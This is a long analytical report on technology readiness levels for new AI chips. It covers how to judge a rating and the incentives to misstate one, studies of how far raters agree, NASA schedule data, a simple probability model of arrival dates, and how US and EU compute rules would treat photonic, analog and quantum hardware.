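Most people who use a readiness rating find it in an investor presentation, a grant application or a review article, and have to judge it without seeing the test files. It helps to check six things, in this order: who assigned the level, what use it was assigned for, which part of the system it covers, what evidence supports it, when it was assigned, and what stake the assessor had in the result.

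Suppose a start-up tells investors in December 2026 that its analog AI chip for data centres is "TRL 7, independently validated". In this invented case, an analyst asks for details and gets these answers:

| Check | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Did someone outside the company assign the level? | No. A university measured the chip's power use, and the company chose the 7 |
| Use | For which job, and in what environment? | Recognising spoken commands in earphones |
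| Part | Does the level cover a component or the whole product? | The whole earphone. The data-centre server and its compiler don't exist yet |
| Evidence | Which tests, under what conditions, and what went wrong? | Forty people wore prototypes for two weeks. The company gives no failure figures |
| Date | When were the tests, and has the design changed since? | March 2025, with an earlier chip a quarter of the size |
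| Stake | What does the rater gain from this level? | A funding round closes in January 2027 |

The earlier chip may well have deserved a 7 for earphones, so the company could have reached its rating without inventing any test results. But if the new chip has only multiplied matrices on a bench, it deserves about a 4 for data centres.

Self-ratings can still be a useful starting point. GAO describes how the US Navy checked the technology for an aircraft's radar-jamming pod in 2019. Two contractors assessed their own designs and demonstrated prototypes, and an independent Navy team then examined the self-assessments and the test data.

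The check on use matters most when a claim is broad, as the quantum ratings showed. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), a paper on rating AI software, proposes a rule that would work equally well for chips. If a developer claims a broad ability but has tested only a narrow one, the rating should be the level the evidence supports for the broad claim. The developer can get a higher rating by narrowing the claim.

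A proven part can drop to a lower readiness level when it is used in a different system. Olechowski and colleagues reproduce part of a NASA flowchart in which a unit that has flown successfully drops from TRL 9 to TRL 5 if engineers put it into a different configuration. By the same logic, a memory chip that has worked for years beside a GPU would need new tests beside an optical processor. NASA's guidance also implies that one new part lowers the rating of a whole vehicle, but an interviewee at the agency said NASA was still considering that question.

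Evidence for a rating is hard to judge without knowing which definitions the rater followed. Alstom, a maker of power equipment, had at least three versions of the scale across its divisions. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier described reviewers who had read the same definition and still disagreed, with one asking for a physical test and another accepting a simulation.

A rating also depends on how the rater handles missing evidence. Vasquez and colleagues built an automated rater from several language models that treats missing evidence as neutral and lowers the level only when a text reveals a gap. This may be fair to the graduate theses they tried it on, but it would reward a chip company for leaving its failure rate out of a brochure. Anyone using a rating should ask for the missing figure and, if it isn't provided, assume the lower of the plausible levels.

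The date of a rating matters because later tests can lower the level as well as raise it. In an American weather-satellite programme that GAO reviewed in 2006, further testing by the contractor showed that one technology was less mature than people had thought.

### How well raters agree

Townes found no sign that anyone had validated NASA's scale. He adapted it and ran a small pilot test of his version, which has ten levels (0 to 9), more precise wording, and examples for drugs, medical devices and other technologies. Before the test, two people who had directed university technology-transfer offices read his version, and both considered seven of the ten definitions clear.

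Townes then invited 22 people experienced in judging technologies to rate ten technologies from one- or two-page summaries like those universities write to attract licensees. Five people responded, one of whom rated only four technologies. The other four rated all ten, then rated them again about two weeks or more later.

In the first round, four raters gave the same technology a 1, a 3, a 5 and an 8. Townes measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters agree perfectly and around 0 if they agree no better than chance. Agreement between raters was about 0 in the first round and 0.21 in the second. Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers was higher, at about 0.56. Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, gave similar results, all below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions.

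Of the 40 repeat ratings, 14 matched the original and 13 differed by at least two levels. One person accounted for seven of those 13, while another's ratings never changed by more than one level, so consistency depends a lot on who does the rating. Townes suggests merging the ten levels into five. With his data, that would have increased matches from 14 to 19, but part of the gain is automatic because raters would have fewer levels to choose from.

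Townes's pilot had too few raters to establish how reliable NASA's scale is, and it tested a different scale. His raters also had no test reports and couldn't question engineers, so a team that follows GAO's steps should produce more reliable ratings. But anyone who rates a chip from a short company brochure has about as little information as Townes's raters had, so the next reader will probably choose a different number.

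Engineers who work with TRLs seem to worry more about system complexity and about planning and review than about whether the ratings are valid. Olechowski and colleagues identified 15 problems from 19 interviews at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google. Seven concerned system complexity, six concerned planning and review, and two (subjectivity and imprecise definitions) concerned the validity of the rating.

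Tomaschek and colleagues then surveyed TRL users about the same list. They had 167 usable responses, of which 113 were complete enough for the ranking. Each of these respondents saw 15 sets of five problems and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every problem came up five times per person, so it could receive up to 565 votes either way:

| Rank | Problem | Votes for most critical | Votes for least critical |
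|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrating components into a system | 237 | 30 |
| 2 | Maturity of the connections between components | 193 | 27 |
| 3 | A change of component or environment | 188 | 41 |
| 4 | Maturity of the system as a whole | 135 | 35 |
| 5 | Likelihood of further progress | 120 | 80 |
| 9 | Subjectivity of the rating | 123 | 106 |

The top four items all concern systems, and they stayed on top however the researchers grouped the respondents. This supports asking early whether an AI accelerator's chip, compiler and memory have run together, which integration levels are meant to record. The order in the middle of the list means little because the scores there were close and opinions varied widely. Subjectivity got nearly as many votes for least critical as for most critical. Random voting would have given it about 113 of each.

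The survey went mainly to members of INCOSE, a society for systems engineers, who could be expected to care about system problems. The invitation reached about 5,370 members, but the researchers received only 190 replies, including those that came through other channels. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Technology readiness levels*, but they used the same number of interviews and the same type of survey. The two studies share authors and probably data, so the second is not independent confirmation.

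The survey respondents were also insiders. An engineer who has worked with a rater for years knows whether that person is an optimist and can allow for it. Subjectivity is probably a bigger problem than the survey suggests for outsiders, such as policymakers who read the rating in a report without knowing the rater.

### Who gains from a high or low rating

Funding rules can give teams a reason to misreport their level. The European Innovation Council's *What is the EIC Transition?* describes an EU programme with grants of up to €2.5 million for developing research results towards a product. Only proposals that start from results at TRL 3 or 4 are eligible. A team therefore has a reason to overstate its level if it is at TRL 2 and to understate it if it is at TRL 5.

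A related EU programme for start-ups, the EIC Accelerator, sets a minimum instead. Applicants in 2026 needed to have completed at least TRL 5, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A company whose chip is between TRL 4 and 5 could call it a 4 in a Transition application and a 5 in an Accelerator application. A blatant misstatement would be risky because applicants face expert evaluators and an interview. But the main part of a Transition proposal is limited to 22 pages, which leaves little room for test reports.

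Subsidy rules can reward a low rating. The European Commission's *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation* (2022) caps the share of a project's cost that governments may pay, and the cap is higher for earlier-stage work. A small company with a €10 million project could receive up to €7 million if the project counts as industrial research, but at most €4.5 million if it counts as experimental development. A lower TRL makes it easier to argue that the project is industrial research.

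Export controls can have the same effect, because they generally exempt basic scientific research. Aalto University's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)* tells the university's researchers that work at TRL 1 or 2 generally counts as basic research for this purpose. Work at TRL 3 or 4 needs a case-by-case decision, and anything above TRL 4 doesn't qualify. A photonics laboratory that wants to share its designs freely with foreign colleagues would be better off with a rating of TRL 2 than TRL 5, even though the higher rating would look better to investors.

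Suppliers also have an incentive to report the rating that customers want. In Tomaschek and colleagues' survey, 75 of the 167 respondents said that their customers required TRLs, so many suppliers know what that rating is. Buyers have incentives of their own. GAO warns that a programme manager may accept an immature technology because its promised performance is vital to winning funds. A cautious buyer may reject a technology that is ready, if a failed purchase would damage their career but a missed opportunity wouldn't. An established GPU supplier would also benefit if customers thought that every alternative was years away.

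Olechowski and colleagues point out that the person who knows a complex technology best, and so ends up rating it, is sometimes the one who leads its development. Optimism, competition for resources, a wish to avoid scrutiny and awareness of money already spent can all affect the rating, even without dishonesty. An engineering manager at the tractor maker John Deere told them that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher than everybody else".

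A rating deserves more weight when it goes against the rater's interests, such as a low one from a start-up that is raising money or a high one from a competitor. The rater's stake in the rating is the last of the six checks because it can't show that a rating is wrong. A company that needs investment may also have an excellent chip, and the test reports are better evidence of the chip's quality than the company's motives are.

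### What a correct rating leaves out

A chip can pass all six checks and still be a poor purchase. GAO says a readiness assessment doesn't measure whether a project can meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance.

Awschalom and colleagues use the Intel 4004, a microprocessor from 1971, as their example of high readiness and poor performance. It had 2,300 transistors, worked on 4 bits at a time, and carried out roughly 50,000 to 100,000 instructions a second. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, from about 2024, has 208 billion transistors and performs 14 to 18 quadrillion low-precision operations a second. Even if each 4004 instruction is generously counted as a full operation, the 4004 would need between 4,400 and 11,400 years to match one second of the GPU's work.

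Both chips could have earned TRL 9 for the jobs their customers gave them. The 4004 was ready to control a calculator, but that rating would not have indicated how useful it was for weather forecasting or how capable its successors would become. It is therefore a mistake to treat a mature product as a powerful one, or to dismiss a technology because its first products are weak.

For a buyer of AI chips, the relevant comparison is with the best GPU available at the time. Suppose a new inference chip has honestly reached TRL 8. The figures are invented:

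| | New chip | Best GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Power | 100 W | 1,200 W |
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Energy per token | 0.10 J | 0.15 J |
| Electricity over five years at $0.10 per kWh | $438 | $5,256 |
| Total cost per unit of speed | $10.44 | $5.66 |

The new chip's maker could truthfully advertise that it uses a third less energy per token than the GPU and costs a quarter as much to buy. The chip would still cost nearly twice as much for the same amount of work, because the purchase price matters far more than electricity here. It might be the better choice if a data centre couldn't get more power at any price.

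If a customer has to spend $5 million adapting its software, that adds $500 per chip to the cost of an order of 10,000 chips, but $50,000 per chip to an order of 100. A small trial could therefore look too expensive even if a large installation would make sense. A TRL for the rated use should cover whether the software works, but not what a particular customer would spend to switch.

Supply can be just as limiting. Replacing 10,000 of these GPUs would take 80,000 of the new chips. If the foundry could deliver 2,000 a month, the order would take more than three years, and newer GPUs would probably be on sale well before it was filled. An MRL helps show whether the foundry can produce chips reliably, but the buyer would still need to ask how much capacity the foundry has free.

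A correct TRL also doesn't show how likely a technology is to reach the next level. An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, a device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Its new valves had never been used undersea, so they were at TRL 3, and the weakest-link rule put the whole device at TRL 3 too. The low rating alarmed managers, but a test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to TRL 5 quickly and with little effort.

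AI chips can differ in the same way. Two analog chips might both be at TRL 4, one because its engineers haven't yet booked a climate chamber and the other because its memory cells wear out a thousand times too soon for training. Nobody knows whether any material would last long enough for the second chip. GAO lists several methods that organisations use alongside TRLs to describe the remaining work, including a five-point scale for the difficulty of reaching the desired level. Including such an estimate with the rating would distinguish these two chips, although the estimate would need its own evidence.

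### The case for using the scale anyway

Defenders of TRLs can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer the scale, because the alternative is often no common measure at all. In 2010, GAO found that the US Department of Energy couldn't tell policymakers how far two key technologies for cutting power plants' carbon emissions had progressed, because it had no standard benchmarks or terms for their maturity. Congress was deciding on climate policy and funding at the time. Even a rough scale would have let officials ask why one project was at level 4 and what it would take to reach level 6.

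A shared vocabulary also makes loose claims easier to challenge. Nobody can disprove a company's claim that its photonic chip is "nearly ready". If the company instead claims TRL 7, a critic can ask where the prototype ran, for how long and in whose data centre. The company may still have stretched the definition, but evidence could now contradict its claim.

Inside an organisation, requiring a certain level can force someone to take responsibility for a risk. If a BP project team wants to use a technology that has missed its target level, it needs a waiver with 15 signatures, including those of engineers, independent verifiers and vice-presidents. According to GAO, an assessment can also protect a programme manager whose superiors are pushing an immature technology into the project.

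GAO calls TRLs "reliable indicators" of a technology's maturity and later success, and supports this with four products. The Comanche helicopter and an anti-tank munition began development with key technologies at TRLs 2 to 5. The helicopter's costs roughly doubled, and the munition's grew by 88%. A Hughes satellite began with its new solar array at TRL 6 and a Jaguar car with its new controls at TRL 8, and neither had any cost growth or delay. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence, particularly since a car is easier to develop than a military helicopter. GAO also says that immature technology was only one of the Comanche's problems.

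The results of larger studies are mixed. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study of 37 American weapon systems in which guidance on technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on delays. They also cite research that found no significant link between whether a programme held a formal readiness assessment and how well it performed. Both findings can be true, because an assessment can't help a programme if its managers ignore the result.

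The scale is easiest to defend when one assessor follows one technology through one programme. If that person always rates a level too high, a move from 5 to 7 still reflects two levels of progress. Raytheon, a defence company, uses readiness assessments this way to decide whether to speed up, slow down or end its own research projects. Townes's raters were more consistent with themselves than with one another, which gives modest support for this use. The advantage disappears when a policymaker compares a 5 from one company with a 7 from another, because the gap may come entirely from differences between the raters.

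## Turning a readiness level into a range of dates

A policymaker who accepts that a photonic chip is at TRL 4 will probably want to know when it could reach TRL 9. The rating alone doesn't give a date, because it reflects the tests the chip has already passed, and the date depends on the tests that remain. The steps between levels also differ in length. *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data* (Jackson, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that a step can be larger for one technology than for another.

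The time needed to advance one TRL can vary widely. *On Characterization of Technology Readiness Level Coefficients for Design* (Fahimian and Behdinan, 2017) lists how long each step took in two NASA projects. A fibre seal for engines took 5.5 years to go from TRL 1 to TRL 5, then 6 more years to reach TRL 6. A method for inspecting aircraft without damaging them took half a year for its first step and a year for each of the next four. A forecast based on the seal's average pace up to TRL 5 would have put TRL 6 more than four years too early.

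### How long each step took at NASA

Both projects come from a study that Peisen and colleagues published in 1999, after interviewing NASA staff about 19 aeronautical technologies. These ranged from grooved runways to the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like a plane. Twelve of the records run all the way to TRL 9, and the other seven stop at TRL 6. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It’s All Rocket Science*, reproduce the full data, which give these times in years:

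| Step | Technologies | Shortest | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 to 5 | 19 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| TRL 5 to 6 | 19 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 22 |
| TRL 6 to 7 | 12 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.1 | 8 |
| TRL 7 to 8 | 12 | 0 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 12 |
| TRL 8 to 9 | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 11 |

A typical step took about a year, but a few took far longer, and a project with five steps ahead of it has five chances to hit a slow one. Adding the median times for each step therefore underestimates the total. The five medians from TRL 4 to TRL 9 add up to 5.6 years, but the median total for the 12 technologies that reached TRL 9 was 9.75 years. The totals ranged from 2 to 42 years. From TRL 6 to TRL 9, they ranged from 1.3 to 19 years, with a median of 5.35.

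Twelve technologies are too few to estimate even the median precisely. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) discusses a method for small samples that uses only the order of the values. For a random sample of 12, there is a 96% chance that the true median lies between the third-shortest and third-longest values. For the time from TRL 4 to TRL 9, those values are 3.4 and 14 years.

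The sample also wasn't random. As El-Khoury and Kenley point out, Peisen and colleagues included only technologies that reached TRL 6 or TRL 9, so abandoned projects are missing. The median of 9.75 years therefore measures how long the successes took, not how long a chip at TRL 4 today will take, if it ever arrives. The interviewees also relied on memory. One technology has exactly 1.9 years for each of the eight steps, so someone probably divided a total equally.

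El-Khoury and Kenley also measured how much the remaining time varied. The standard deviation was more than 10 years at TRL 5 but only 5.6 years at TRL 6, and they read the drop as support for GAO's advice to mature a technology before building a product around it. The advice may be sound, but the drop is weak evidence for it because it comes mostly from one technology, the tiltrotor, which spent 22 years between TRL 5 and TRL 6. Without the tiltrotor, the standard deviation would fall only from 4.6 years to 4.4.

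A project's early speed helps predict how quickly it will complete the next few steps, but not so much the last ones. Technologies that moved quickly from TRL 2 to 3 usually moved quickly from 3 to 4, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between the speed of the step from 3 to 4 and the speed of the step from 6 to 7 was only 0.11. One likely reason is that after TRL 6 a technology often passes from a research laboratory to the people who develop products. A chip start-up that went from TRL 2 to TRL 5 in two years has shown that it is good at laboratory work, which may not help much with qualification tests.

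A larger data set exists, covering 582 US Army technologies, but it records the dates that projects promised, not the dates they achieved.

### Technologies that stopped partway

Riblets are tiny grooves, similar to those on a shark's skin, that reduce the drag on an aircraft. NASA flew them on a Learjet in 1986, measured 8% less drag, and judged them to be at TRL 6. *Total Technology Readiness Level*, by Yu, Wahls and colleagues, explains that the grooved film then had wear and maintenance problems that the test flights hadn't covered. In 2021 two companies announced that they would fit a version to Lufthansa's cargo planes the following year, 36 years after the Learjet flight. An observer in 1986 could not have predicted such a long delay from any of NASA's nine levels.

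Other stalls have causes outside the technology itself. Ford worked on voice controls for cars for about ten years without getting beyond TRL 5. In 1993 the company found that processors were now fast enough, memory was cheap enough, and drivers wanted the feature. The controls were in a Jaguar by the 1999 model year. An optical accelerator could similarly stall for years until someone else developed a cheaper laser, and then advance quickly.

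Even a TRL 9 rating can be premature. GAO counted the Hughes satellite as a success because its development stayed on schedule. But according to Fahimian and Behdinan, its solar arrays lost power after launches between 1999 and 2001, and insurance claims for six spacecraft totaled $1.04 billion. An analog AI chip could similarly launch on schedule and then fail in customers' hands because its memory cells wear out after two years.

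### How far programmes overran their schedules

Instead of timing each step, Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual lengths of 28 NASA programmes. They calculated the slippage of each as:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) / first estimate

The last column below applies their averages to a plan that was supposed to take five years:

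| TRL at the start | Average slippage | A five-year plan takes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

Slippage varies widely around the averages. At every level, at least one programme finished almost on time. Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the worst cases, which gives slippage of about 210% for TRL 4 and 67% for TRL 6. They recommend adding a schedule margin based on how much risk a manager will accept. For a programme that starts at TRL 6, a margin of 30% leaves a 50% chance of finishing late, 43% leaves a 20% chance, and 56% leaves a 5% chance.

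These margins are probably too small. Dubos and colleagues calculated them by assuming that slippage follows a normal distribution (a symmetrical bell curve), though they acknowledged having too little data to check this. Under that assumption, a slippage of 67% at TRL 6 should happen about once in 90 programmes. But 67% is their own fitted worst case, and they had only about six programmes at each level, so long delays seem to be more common than a normal distribution implies.

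The levels in the table are also averages of each programme's component TRLs, weighted by cost and rounded down, whereas GAO recommends using the TRL of the least mature component. A programme in the row for TRL 4 may therefore have had some components at TRL 2 or 3. A chip whose least mature component is at TRL 4 would probably have a higher average, so its expected slippage might be closer to the rows for TRL 5 or 6.

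Researchers dispute how much of the slippage TRL explains. Dubos and colleagues report that their curve accounts for 94% of the variation, but they fitted it to five averages, which removes the differences between programmes at the same level. The risk analyst Edmund Conrow repeated the calculations in a later version of the study. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, he obtained 52% in one case and 2% in the other after correcting for the small sample. The general pattern is still plausible, and GAO's two immature weapons fit it. The Comanche helicopter ran 120% late and the anti-tank munition 62%.

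Any such correction starts from the company's own schedule, so it is of no use if the company never had a realistic plan. If a photonic chip company at TRL 6 promises a product in three years, adding a margin of 43% would make that about 4.3 years.

### Do aerospace figures apply to chips?

Some evidence suggests that development times are similar across fields. Crépin and colleagues compared the NASA data with US Department of Energy projects to stabilise nuclear materials and found no statistically significant difference. But the department had used a different maturity scale, and the researchers tried 33 ways of converting it into TRLs before choosing one. With so few projects, the test could also have missed a real difference. The researchers also report that the satellite navigation system GPS took 10.6 years to go from TRL 4 to TRL 9, which is close to the NASA median, though GPS is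 also an aerospace project.

Chips are easier to test in the field than aircraft. A company can put 50 prototype cameras on poles without an aviation authority's approval, and a failure injures nobody. But every change to a chip's layout requires another foundry run, which usually takes months.

Differences within NASA's sample may be more informative than the average. An information system for managing traffic on airport runways and taxiways went from TRL 4 to TRL 9 in 2 years, while a new wing shape took 16. A compiler for an optical chip may progress more like the traffic system, and the optical core more like the wing. The pattern of many short steps and a few very long ones probably carries over to chips, though the exact medians may not.

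The history of chipmaking offers a more direct comparison. Awschalom and colleagues give three examples to argue for patience with quantum hardware:

| Technology | Early milestone | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | Joint work by US national laboratories and industry began in the mid-1990s | First use in manufacturing in 2019 | About 24 years |
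| Atomic layer deposition | Developed in the 1960s and 1970s | Use in making microelectronics in the 2000s | About 30 to 40 years |
| Silicon ring modulators | First demonstrated around 2005 | Dense circuits from commercial foundries by 2025 | Up to 20 years |

Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest features of today's chips with light of a very short wavelength. Atomic layer deposition coats a surface with a film so even that it covers the sides of three-dimensional transistors as well as the top. A ring modulator is a loop of waveguide that switches light on and off to encode data. The first ones were 12 micrometres across.

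All three took longer than the typical NASA technology, but they don't prove that new chips need 20 years. All three succeeded, so they have the same bias as the NASA sample. The dates don't mark TRLs, and the work may not have been continuous. Chipmakers had little need for atomic layer deposition until they adopted new insulating materials and transistor shapes. The modulators may also have been ready for foundries well before 2025.

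The first two examples are manufacturing methods, which a chipmaker can't adopt until they are reliable enough for an entire factory. They are most relevant to hardware that needs a new material or process, such as memory cells made of perovskite. A photonic processor built from a foundry's standard components doesn't have to wait for that. Ring modulators are the closest match for photonic computing, but they are mostly used to send data, which is easier than calculating with light.

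### A simple model

*An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (Kenley and El-Khoury, 2012) sorts schedule models by how much they assume. Those with the weakest assumptions assume only that a technology passes through the levels in order. Others assume that each step has its own typical range of times, or that early steps help to predict later ones. Those with the strongest assumptions treat the TRL number itself as a measure of risk. The model below makes fairly weak assumptions, with a range of times for each step and no special meaning for the number.

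Its two inputs are invented. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failure ends the project. Each step also takes a random time with a mean of two years, drawn from an exponential distribution, which produces many short waits and a few very long ones. The chance of completing k steps within t years is then:

P = 0.8ᵏ × [1 − e^(−t/2) × Σ (t/2)ⁱ / i!], with i running from 0 to k − 1

The first part is the chance that every step succeeds. The part in brackets is the chance that the work finishes in time if every step succeeds.

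A chip at TRL 4 has five steps left to reach TRL 9. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. For t = 10 years, t/2 is 5, so the chance of finishing within ten years if every step succeeds is 1 − e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 12.5 + 20.8 + 26.0), or 0.56. Multiplying 0.33 by 0.56 gives a 0.18 chance that the chip reaches TRL 9 within ten years.

A chip at TRL 6 has three steps to go, which all succeed with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. The chance of finishing them within ten years is 1 − e⁻⁵ × (1 + 5 + 12.5), or 0.88, and the product is 0.45. The table gives the results for a rating made in December 2026. The last column is the period in which 80% of the successful projects would arrive, leaving out the earliest and latest 10%:

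| Starting level | Ever reaches TRL 9 | Within six years | Within ten years | If it succeeds, 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 | 33% | 6% | 18% | 2031 to 2042 |
| TRL 5 | 41% | 14% | 30% | 2030 to 2040 |
| TRL 6 | 51% | 30% | 45% | 2029 to 2037 |

Two competent raters can easily differ by two levels. If one gives a chip a 4 and the other a 6, its chance of reaching TRL 9 within ten years is 18% under the lower rating and 45% under the higher. Its chance of doing so within six years is almost five times as high under the higher rating. The date ranges for the two ratings overlap so much that the disagreement looks minor, so a forecast should always include the chance that the chip never reaches TRL 9. For the lower rating, an analyst could write that the chip has a one-in-three chance of ever reaching TRL 9 and, if it does, an 80% chance of doing so between 2031 and 2042.

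The NASA data provide a rough check on the timing. Because that sample contains only successes, the fair comparison is with the part of the formula in brackets:

| Journey | Model, successes only | NASA technologies |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 4 to 9 within six years | 18% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| TRL 4 to 9 within ten years | 56% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| TRL 6 to 9 within six years | 58% | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| TRL 6 to 9 within ten years | 88% | 9 of 12 (75%) |

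The match is good for such a crude model, so a mean of two years per step is at least reasonable for aircraft. The model produces too few very fast projects and too few very slow ones, and it would almost never produce one as slow as the tiltrotor, which took 42 years. The check can't test the 0.8, because nobody recorded how many of NASA's technologies failed.

### Changing the assumptions

The results depend heavily on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Each row below changes one of them and gives the new chance of reaching TRL 9 within ten years, or of reaching volume production where the row says so:

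| Change | From TRL 4 | From TRL 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 45% |
| Each step succeeds with probability 0.7 | 9% | 30% |
| Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 | 33% | 64% |
| Half of all designs have a hidden flaw | 30% | 69% |
| Funding stops for two years | 12% | 39% |
| Volume production takes three more years | 9% | 35% |
| AI shortens the mean step to 1.1 years | 31% | 51% |

A chip that passes one test is more likely to be sound, and so to pass the next, but the original model treats the steps as independent. In the row on hidden flaws, half of the designs at TRL 4 are sound and pass every step, while the other half pass each step with probability 0.6. The average chance of passing the first step is still 0.8, but the chance of passing all five rises from 33% to 54% because the sound designs never fail. By TRL 6, many of the flawed designs have dropped out and about 74% of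 those left are sound, so a design that has reached TRL 6 is also more likely to pass each later step.

The exponential distribution has a similar weakness, because it gives a chip that has spent eight years at TRL 4 the same chance of advancing in the next year as one that has just reached that level. A long stay is usually a bad sign, though Ford's voice controls show that it can also mean something else is holding the technology up.

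**Constant funding.** A two-year funding gap leaves only eight years of work in a decade, even if the team stays together. If the engineers find other jobs, the gap may end the project. But more money doesn't necessarily help. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, analysed which energy innovation projects were likely to reach TRL 7 or higher. The starting TRL, expected final TRL and project length predicted success, but the amount of funding had no significant effect once the model included those factors. All of these projects had some funding, so the result doesn't apply to a company that runs out of money.

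**Manufacturing.** A chip can reach TRL 9 in cameras when only a few hundred copies exist, but a policymaker may care more about when a foundry can make a hundred thousand of them. If that took three years longer than reaching TRL 9, a chip now at TRL 4 would have half the chance of getting there within ten years. The delay would probably be shorter for a chip used in frontier training, because it can't reach TRL 9 without thousands of copies, so its makers would already have solved part of the manufacturing problem.

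**The speed of research.** The NASA study dates from 1999, and the chipmaking examples are older. People did nearly all the research then, while AI systems now do a growing share of it. AI systems could shorten the design, simulation and programming in a step, but making the chips in a foundry and running lifetime tests would still take time.

If an average two-year step consists of one year of desk work and one year of waiting for hardware and tests, and AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the whole step takes 1.1 years, which is less than twice as fast. The effect is greatest over short periods. For a chip at TRL 4, the chance of reaching TRL 9 within six years rises from 6% to 21%, while the chance within ten years rises from 18% to 31%. The chance can't exceed 33% over any period unless the steps also become more likely to succeed.

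AI may well also improve each step's chance of success, by finding design flaws before anyone pays for a wafer. If each step also succeeded with probability 0.9, the ten-year chance from TRL 4 would be 56%, three times the original figure. Forecasts based on old records are therefore more likely to be too late than too early, especially for compilers and other software. The records are a better guide to steps that depend on heat, wear or factory construction.

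### Several companies, and better inputs

A regulator often needs to know when the first chip of a new kind will arrive, not when a particular company will succeed. If five companies each have a chip at TRL 4 and an independent 18.3% chance of reaching TRL 9 within ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.183)⁵, or 64%. Technopolis Group uses a more general version of this calculation for funders, in which each project has its own probability. The companies' chances are probably linked, as with DARPA's six quantum companies, so the true figure would be lower than 64%, but at least 18.3%.

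Evidence about the actual chip should also replace general probabilities. GAO describes a method called the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, in which assessors list the work needed to reach the next level, its cost, how long it will take and the likelihood that it can't be done. For the two analog chips at TRL 4 discussed earlier, an assessor might give the one waiting for a climate chamber a 95% chance of reaching TRL 5, and the one with short-lived memory cells a 20% chance. If each later step had an 80% chance of success, the first chip would have a 39% chance of ever reaching TRL 9, and the second an 8% chance.

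Expert knowledge of a company's plans can change an estimate even more. The simple model gives a machine at TRL 3 or 4 only a 4% to 9% chance of reaching TRL 9 by the end of 2033, DARPA's deadline for a worthwhile quantum computer. DARPA, which has examined confidential designs and is considering several companies, expects at least one to succeed.

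## Using readiness ratings in AI governance

Suppose a regulator has a readiness rating for a new AI chip and a range of dates for its arrival. The right next step depends partly on whether existing rules cover the chip. If they don't, work on changing them may need to start years before the chip is ready.

### How current rules would treat new hardware

Officials wrote most of today's rules with digital chips in mind. The table shows whether four of them could count the work of other machines:

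| Rule | What officials count | Photonic or analog chip | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | Operations per second, multiplied by their length in bits | Unclear | No, but a separate control applies |
| US export controls on quantum computers | Qubits and error rates | Not applicable | Yes, for most designs |
| EU AI Act | Floating-point operations used in training | Not literally, but an auditor can usually estimate an equivalent | No agreed conversion |
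| China's draft export controls | Training operations, model size, model ranking, chip features and cluster size | Partly | Only through model size and ranking |

**US controls on AI chips.** The American list of goods that need an export licence appears in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. As of August 2026, it rated AI chips by their "total processing performance" (TPP):

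TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre.

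Applying the formula to the speeds given earlier, and assuming 8-bit operations for every chip except Lightmatter's, gives these scores:

| Chip | Speed (TOPS) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (without the bonus for zero weights) | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Lightmatter processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | 63.1 | 8 | 505 |
| Loihi 2 | 33.9 | 8 | 271 |
| Lightelligence PACE | 2.7 | 8 | 22 |

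None of the new chips reaches 1,600, so the wording of the rule would matter only for a faster successor. The entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", but the formula adds up the performance of "all processing units". Lightmatter's package includes digital control chips, so one official could count both the digital parts and the optical cores. Another could count only the digital parts, which do little of the multiplication, and get a far lower score. A note to the entry lists neural and in-memory processors as examples but doesn't specify whether analog ones count.

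Performance density is also a problem because it is calculated by dividing TPP by the area of logic chips with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced factories. Suppose a photonic processor twice as fast as Lightmatter's has a TPP of 2,096, with 700 mm² of optical chips and a 100 mm² control chip. If the control chip has non-planar transistors, the density is about 21 and the product falls into the strictest category. If it has older, flat transistors, the formula divides by zero and gives no result. Counting all 800 mm² would give a density of 2.6, which is low enough that the entry would not cover the product.

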